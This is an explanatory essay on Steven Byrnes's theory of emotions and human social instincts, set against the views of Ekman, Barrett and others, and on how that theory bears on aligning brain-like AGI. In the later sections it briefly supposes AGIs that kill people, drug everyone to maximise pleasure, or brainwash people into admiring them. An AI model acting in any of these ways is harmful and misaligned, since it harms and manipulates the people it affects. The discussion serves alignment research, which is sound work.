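The commenter who asked about Ekman's list also thought Byrnes had left out feelings, which are what most people mean by emotions. Ekman had compared his views with those of Buddhist meditators, so he was presumably interested in experience as well as observable behavior.

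Byrnes replied that he was reluctant to define "emotion", but he suggested that an emotional state could be defined by which hormones, neuropeptides (small proteins that neurons use as signals) and groups of cells in the hypothalamus and brainstem are active at a given moment. A person can be in such a state without being aware of it. When the commenter resisted, Byrnes proposed calling it a "florp" so that they could stop arguing about the word. Depending on their florp, people may tend to punch, tend to cry, or be equally likely to do either. Thoughts, including emotion concepts, can change a person's florp.

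On this definition, babies and animals have emotional states even if they have no emotion concepts. Byrnes thinks this fits ordinary speech. Someone who says a dog is angry is making a claim about the dog that helps predict what it will do, and the claim could be true of a puppy that has never learned a concept of anger. The commenter objected that nobody can use the definition without scanning brains, which is not how Ekman or Barrett worked. Byrnes answered that people already infer these hidden states from behavior, and that his definition begins to explain what they are inferring.

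That is a reasonable defence of the definition, but it doesn't explain why any of these states feels like something. Researchers haven't agreed on whether it needs to. Rust (2026) notes in *Emotions, Moods, and Affective States* (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science) that some researchers use "emotion" only where there is evidence of subjective experience, while others use it more broadly.

The commenter's argument about fear was more successful. Ekman put freezing, fighting and fleeing under fear, but of the three, only freezing involves a strong response from the parasympathetic nervous system, which slows the heart. Byrnes largely agreed. He thinks everyday emotion words mix a person's internal state with their situation, and that Ekman overestimated how much the situation reveals about the state. Ekman did distinguish several kinds of fearful experience within one family, but Byrnes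 thought he should have gone further and said that fear is "not really a 'family' in the first place". Here Byrnes sides with Barrett against Ekman, who required every instance of fear to share a theme.

### Does the brain contain innate programs at all?

Byrnes wondered why Barrett might accept that vomiting and freezing are universal but reject an innate Duchenne smile. Barrett and Finlay (2018) suggest an answer in *Concepts, goals and the control of survival-related behaviors*, where they doubt that any defensive behavior has its own pre-programmed circuit. If they are right, even freezing can be universal without being innate in Byrnes's sense.

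Their main example is the larval zebrafish, which is about five millimetres long and has almost no experience. When something looms, the fish can bend into a C shape and flip away in under 24 milliseconds, using large brainstem cells called Mauthner neurons. If it has another 50 milliseconds, those neurons gradually stop contributing to the computation, and its escapes become harder for a predator to anticipate. With up to 200 milliseconds, it can take hiding places into account, using computation throughout the brain.

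Barrett and Finlay argue that behavior looks more rigid in the laboratory because researchers put a rodent in a box with nowhere to hide and no companions to warn it. They also point out that running uphill takes different muscle contractions from running on the flat. One goal can therefore lead to many patterns of movement, which an animal's brain assembles as needed.

This seriously challenges the idea that a behavior is a fixed list of muscles to contract, but it is weaker evidence against the idea that some reactions depend on wiring that the genome specifies. The zebrafish's fastest escape uses particular cells in the brainstem, and the fish has had hardly any time to learn it. Barrett and Finlay also concede that intentions may not fully control the most basic reflexes, such as startling. And they discuss defense, where predictable prey gets eaten. A smile doesn't face that pressure,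 so it could be more stereotyped.

Barrett and Finlay connect their view to active inference, a mathematical theory in which the brain continually predicts its sensory input and acts on those predictions. Barrett's account of emotion draws on the same theory. Byrnes found her discussion of it "pretty confused and incoherent", but only because he thinks that of every discussion of active inference. He refers readers to another of his posts instead of arguing the point, so the essay gives no reason to reject her account.

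Byrnes is closer to Barrett and Finlay on some details than his dismissal implies. Both sides think that the brain prepares the body for events before they happen, and that the cerebellum makes predictions to compensate for slow signals. Byrnes guesses that the cerebellum contains about 300,000 short-term predictors. They differ over where the predictions get their content. Byrnes thinks many of them anticipate specific reactions that the genome has wired into the Steering Subsystem, which can override the predictions. Barrett and Finlay instead propose a single predictive scheme for the whole brain, with no separate set of innate programs.

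### A rival reconciliation

Wood and Coan (2023), in *Beyond nature versus nurture*, also try to reconcile evolved emotions with constructed ones, but by comparing emotions to walking. Evolution shaped human bodies for walking, but on their view no gene contains instructions for a gait. Children find an efficient gait by trial and error, and they end up walking alike because they have similar bodies and walk on similar ground. People also change gait in the same ways when they cross sand or ice. A simulated pair of legs can learn to walk too, if it is given the goal of traveling efficiently.

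Wood and Coan think fear emerges through experience. Newborns are either fussy or content, and can't run from anything. As children grow, they meet threats, learn to escape them and repeat what works, until the brain and body settle readily into a particular state. Wood and Coan call such states attractors, and compare them to gullies that deepen as water runs through them. Most people acquire similar attractors because they face similar problems with similar bodies.

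Wood and Coan object to compromises in which learning modifies innate emotion programs, because these assume that scientists can separate what people are born with from what happens to them later. Byrnes does separate the innate from the learned, and assigns them to different parts of the brain. But his position isn't quite one of these compromises, since he doesn't think there are innate programs for emotions like anger. Wood and Coan deny that either a cluster of cells deep in the brain or an emotion concept switches emotions on and off. They agree with Byrnes, against Barrett, that a person can have an emotion without having a concept of it.

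Wood and Coan's account of smiling is a version of the usefulness theory. Smiling slightly changes the shape of the vocal tract, which makes a person sound smaller and so less threatening. People could learn through reinforcement and imitation to smile when they want to seem friendly. This might explain why adults everywhere smile at each other, but it doesn't explain why newborns smile in their sleep, before they could have learned that it works. Byrnes's view explains that better. Wood and Coan's account does better with fear, which newborns don't show and which Byrnes already doubts is a single thing.

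Wood and Coan also disagree with Byrnes about how to identify an emotion. They think many different patterns of brain and bodily activity can produce the same fear, so they classify emotions by a person's goals, such as escaping a threat. Under Byrnes's definition, sufficiently different patterns in the hypothalamus and brainstem would be different emotional states, even if the person was trying to escape in every case.

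## Why does the question matter to his work on AI safety?

In *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, Byrnes tells his regular readers that the essay doesn't mention AI safety and is only "vaguely related" to his long-term research project. The connection comes from his other writings, some of which refer back to the essay.

He has worked on that project since 2019. People have drives that lead to compassion, friendship, spite and a sense of fairness, and in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, first posted in 2024, he asks how these drives work. He hopes for an answer that looks like pseudocode (a readable outline of a computer program) and fits everyday experience, evolution and the brain's wiring. He thinks someone may one day build artificial general intelligence (AGI) with algorithms similar to the brain's. Its designers would need to make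 it care about people's welfare as an end in itself. Humans sometimes care about each other this way, so he wants to start by finding out why.

Byrnes compares innate drives to the reward function in reinforcement learning, the part of a program that determines which outcomes count as good. Programmers would have to write that part of a brain-like AGI. He thinks neuroscientists have written thousands of papers on how the brain learns from rewards and almost none on what its reward function is. In his list of open problems, he gives reverse-engineering human social instincts five stars out of five. He gives three stars to checking whether his theories about the brain are true, although he says readers should throw out his whole series on brain-like AGI if those theories are wrong.

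He doesn't want to copy every human instinct into a machine. He would leave out spite and status-seeking, for example. Asterisk shares his view that some of the most relevant insights for aligning AI will come from studying how the brain's innate part trains the part that learns.

### What the extreme views would imply

Byrnes doesn't say what the two extreme positions would mean for this project, but readers can infer it. If facial expressions and social reactions were all convention, there would be no innate circuits to find, and people would get their compassion entirely from their upbringing. The anti-Ekman position is only about faces, so it doesn't strictly imply this. But anyone who thinks that even smiling is arbitrary will probably doubt that compassion has an innate basis.

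If English emotion words matched innate circuits one to one, the project would be much easier. Neuroscientists could look for an "anger" circuit and a "compassion" circuit, and programmers could copy the second and leave out the first. In a footnote to *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes explains that he uses English emotion words for brainstem signals only because he has no better ones. He warns that the match is never perfect and refers readers to his essay on Barrett and Ekman.

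His compromise therefore makes the work harder. There are circuits to find, but emotion words are a poor guide to what they do. He also has to explain how genetically wired circuits can respond to learned concepts.

### The symbol grounding problem

In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes imagines that an acquaintance, Rita, says something about politics implying that she thinks he is stupid. He believes that people have an innate drive to feel liked and admired, with circuitry in the hypothalamus or brainstem. But to understand the insult, he needs learned concepts of Rita, of politics and of what people imply without saying it. In his model, the cortex stores these concepts as unlabelled entries, something like "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". As with the mouse and the dark shape overhead, the genome can't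 wire the drive directly to them.

Different regions of the cortex handle different kinds of information, but that helps only a little. Hearing that Xiu finds you cute involves the same kinds of information as hearing that Fang does, but the two may feel very different. Saying that the brain learns the connection between what you hear and what you feel isn't enough either, because a learning algorithm needs a signal for when it is right, and some part of the brain has to calculate that signal.

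Young geese show how evolution might solve a simple version of the problem. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling becomes attached to a conspicuous object, usually its mother but sometimes a boot or a box. Byrnes suggests that during those hours a crude detector in its brain trains a short-term predictor on whatever the gosling is looking at, then stops permanently. The predictor's output travels along a connection that the genome specified, so innate circuits can use it to make the gosling follow its mother. Byrnes offers this explanation as an exercise and hasn't read enough of the research to know whether it is correct. This method wouldn't work for insults, which have no characteristic look.

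Byrnes's solution for social instincts relies on bodily states. Suppose a man imagines a friend's point of view and realises she is looking at a saxophone. His Steering Subsystem can't do anything with this, because it has no innate signal for saxophones. It does have signals for physiological arousal, body temperature and goosebumps, each with a fixed role in its wiring. If the man's brain could turn "she is stressed" into an arousal signal, with some indication that the arousal isn't his own, an innate circuit could respond.

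Byrnes concludes that social instincts can respond directly only to what other people seem to feel, not to what they see or think. On this view, Rita's remark hurts because of how she seems to feel about him.

He admits another possible conclusion, which is that the problem has no solution and his theory that the cortex learns from scratch is wrong. The problem is partly a consequence of that theory, because someone who believes that babies are born with a few social concepts doesn't face it in this form.

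### Laughter

Byrnes worked out an easier case first, in *A Theory of Laughter* (August 2023). He accepts the popular idea that laughter is a signal of play, like a dog's play bow or the ultrasonic chirps that rats make when someone tickles them. Young animals play-fight to practise for real fights, and the signal makes it less likely that practice will turn into the real thing. In the original version, a person laughs when the hypothalamus and brainstem have

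- some evidence of danger
- stronger evidence of safety at the same time
- evidence of being in a social situation.

Evidence of danger, as he means it, is the kind of signal that speeds up the heart, whatever the person consciously believes. He later preferred "high-stakes" to "dangerous", because asking someone on a date is high-stakes but not dangerous.

When a friend tickles a woman's neck, for example, the touch startles her, but she laughs because she knows she is safe with this friend. If an attacker did the same thing, she would scream. She can't tickle herself because her own hand doesn't startle her. If her friend finds the most ticklish spot, the evidence of danger becomes too strong and she pushes the hand away.

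In December 2024 Byrnes dropped the social condition. An autistic reader had found it puzzling, and Byrnes had come to think that autistic people are especially likely to lack the innate signal of a social situation, so his theory seemed to predict that they would never laugh. He had included the condition partly because the psychologist Robert Provine found that people laugh 30 times less often when alone. Byrnes now explains that difference in other ways, such as people making a small laugh louder for others to hear. He was right to give up a condition that made a false prediction. But if the theory fits a thirtyfold difference with or without that condition, the difference is a weak test of it. Byrnes concedes that readers could fairly accuse him of explaining away counterexamples.

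The theory also illustrates his compromise between Ekman and Barrett. Laughter is innate, but it doesn't correspond to "happiness" or "amusement". Provine's assistants judged only 10% to 20% of the remarks just before a laugh to be even remotely funny. A classmate's laugh may show contempt when a boy in middle school drops a contact lens and asks for help, while a wife's laugh may show sympathy when her husband complains about his dysfunctional company. In both cases the listener has to use what he has learned about people to work out why the other person laughed.

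Byrnes hasn't found the neurons responsible for laughter. One candidate is the parvafox nucleus, a small group of cells in the hypothalamus, because rodents laughed less than a tenth as much after researchers destroyed it on both sides. But other studies link those cells to defensive behavior, and the researchers may have accidentally damaged nearby cells. The evidence that the circuit is outside the cortex is better, because rats play almost normally after surgeons remove their cortex, though Byrnes couldn't find measurements of whether they still chirp.

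He calls the theory "mainly just a warm-up" for his safety work. An AGI with only this circuit might laugh like a psychopath while killing everyone.

### Compassion and spite

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* deals with drives that matter more for safety. Byrnes builds them from four ingredients and illustrates the process with a tyrannical boss, Zoe. Suppose Sam works for her and notices that she looks stressed.

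The first ingredient is a set of crude, innate detectors in Sam's brainstem that respond to faces, voices and ways of walking. They turn on a signal that Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is another member of the same species). The second ingredient is the short-term predictor, which lets the flag turn on when Sam merely thinks about Zoe.

The third is control over attention and learning. If someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears, the brainstem forces attention onto the spider, so the person learns to associate the jolt of arousal with spiders rather than with Swift. The brain can also turn off learning for a predictor when attention is elsewhere. Byrnes uses this to give Sam two predictors of arousal, each of which learns only while Sam is paying attention to its input. One uses what he sees, and learns that Zoe's approach usually means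 stress for him. The other uses his sense of his own body, and learns the trivial-sounding fact that feeling stressed goes with being physically aroused.

The fourth ingredient combines these. When the flag turns on, Sam's brain stops attending to his own bodily signals for a fraction of a second. The part of his cortex that represents bodily feelings then represents whatever best fits his other thoughts, which are about Zoe. Since she looks stressed, it represents stress. The second predictor responds as it would to Sam's own stress, but because the flag is on, his Steering Subsystem treats the stress as Zoe's.

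Byrnes calls this a "transient empathetic simulation". He thinks even that may be an overstatement, because Sam only needs to associate Zoe with stress, not take her perspective.

The same mechanism can detect whether Zoe seems pleased or displeased. Whether Sam cares depends on two more signals, one for whether she is a friend or an enemy and one for how much is at stake. Byrnes gives no equation, but a rough version would be

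reward ∝ a × f × d,

where a is Sam's arousal on noticing Zoe, f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and d is positive if she seems pleased and negative if she seems displeased. If Zoe is a friend, her displeasure gives Sam a negative reward, which is compassion. If she is an enemy, the two negatives multiply to a positive reward, which is schadenfreude. One circuit therefore produces two reactions that English treats as opposites, which is a good example of why Byrnes doesn't expect to find a circuit for each emotion word.

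He argues that the same circuit also produces a third drive, the desire to be liked, which made Rita's remark hurt. When Zoe makes eye contact with Sam, she is probably thinking about him, and his circuit responds most strongly to her feelings at those moments. Over time, Sam learns to want her to feel good about him in particular.

Byrnes describes the background and the first two ingredients as "rock-solid" in his mind, and he feels "pretty good" about the other two. He is less confident about the specific instincts, which he calls "much more new and speculative" and oversimplified at best.

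Nobody has identified the neurons for the main signals. Byrnes guesses that the flag is in the medial preoptic hypothalamus, and suggests finding it by tracing where the brainstem's face detector sends its output. Some indirect evidence comes from animals. In one experiment, rats freed other rats from restraints only if the two were on friendly terms. But Byrnes points out that rats might do this because they find another rat's happy squeak rewarding, which wouldn't require his circuit. His theory also predicts that people with weak arousal responses, such as thrill-seekers, will tend to care more about status relative to compassion, though he says he hasn't checked this.

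The changes he lists up to November 2025 are to links, wording and references, and add no experimental results. The third version of the preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, appeared in May 2026, and the aim stated in its abstract is still only to "sketch an answer". The case for the circuit therefore rests mostly on how well it fits everyday experience and the rest of his model.

### Putting social drives into a machine

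In November 2025 Byrnes published two posts on what the circuit would do in everyday life. *Social drives 1* covers "Sympathy Reward", which runs from compassion to dehumanization. *Social drives 2* covers "Approval Reward", which he connects with seeking status and with following and enforcing norms. He writes in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* that Approval Reward is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other.

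One reader objected that a desire for approval can keep a norm going but can't start it. For instance, people sometimes punish harmless "fashion crimes", and something else must have made them start caring about those. The reply was that social dynamics can arise from non-social causes and then sustain themselves. That is plausible, but it means the circuit alone doesn't determine which norms people end up with.

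In notes from July, Byrnes (2026) considers aligning AI through human-like social drives. He worries that an AGI with only Sympathy Reward would want people to feel as much pleasure as possible, and might strap everyone to tables and drug them. Approval Reward could counteract this, since it leads humans to take pride in being honest and to respect what others want. But a powerful AGI that craved approval might also brainwash people into admiring it.

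The innate detectors matter here too, because they influence whom the AGI would care about. If they missed some people, the AGI might be indifferent to those people. If they responded too readily, it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

### Could people learn to be social?

Byrnes gives several reasons to think the drive to feel liked is innate. Children crave admiration from a very young age, even when it brings them no obvious benefit. Adults would be more pleased to hear that Tom Hanks admires them than that an obscure bureaucrat does, even if the bureaucrat could do more for them. He also thinks the drive exists in every culture but varies a lot between individuals, and is almost absent in some psychopaths. He would expect a learned strategy, such as scratching an itch with one's fingernails, to vary less.

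Shir Atzil, Barrett and colleagues took the opposite view in *Growing a Social Brain* (2018). They argued that the evidence doesn't show humans are born with a brain system for social bonding. Babies can't survive without other people to regulate their bodies, for example by feeding them and keeping them warm. That dependence may be enough to make people important to a baby, who can then learn to be social without any innate social drive.

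This theory can explain much of what Byrnes describes. A child who learns that approval brings food and comfort may go on wanting approval when it brings neither. Every baby needs care, so the drive could appear in every culture without being innate. The theory doesn't explain psychopaths who grew up with adequate care as easily, though people may also differ in how they learn.

Some of Byrnes's online critics also give the credit to immersion in a culture. One argued that people learn to be nice because others respond well to it. Someone who moves from a religious village to a big city may find that quoting the Bible no longer earns approval but being nice still does, so the lesson to be nice becomes more general. Byrnes answers that any such motivation must ultimately depend on something innately rewarding. Atzil and her colleagues could agree, and name food and warmth as the innate rewards.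 They disagree with Byrnes about whether any innate reward is specifically social. He cites studies in which groups of neurons in the rodent hypothalamus control innate social reactions. These studies count against the idea that all social behavior is learned, at least in rodents, but they don't establish that humans have a circuit for compassion.

In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 12. Two paths forward*, Byrnes rejects the "perhaps-tempting-but-mistaken idea" that raising an AGI in a loving human family would be enough to make it safe. In his model, what an AGI learns to want depends on its reward function as well as on the experience a family can provide. Atzil and her colleagues weren't writing about AI, but their theory gives no more reason to rely on a loving family, because a baby needs its family to stay alive and an AGI wouldn't unless its designers built it to.
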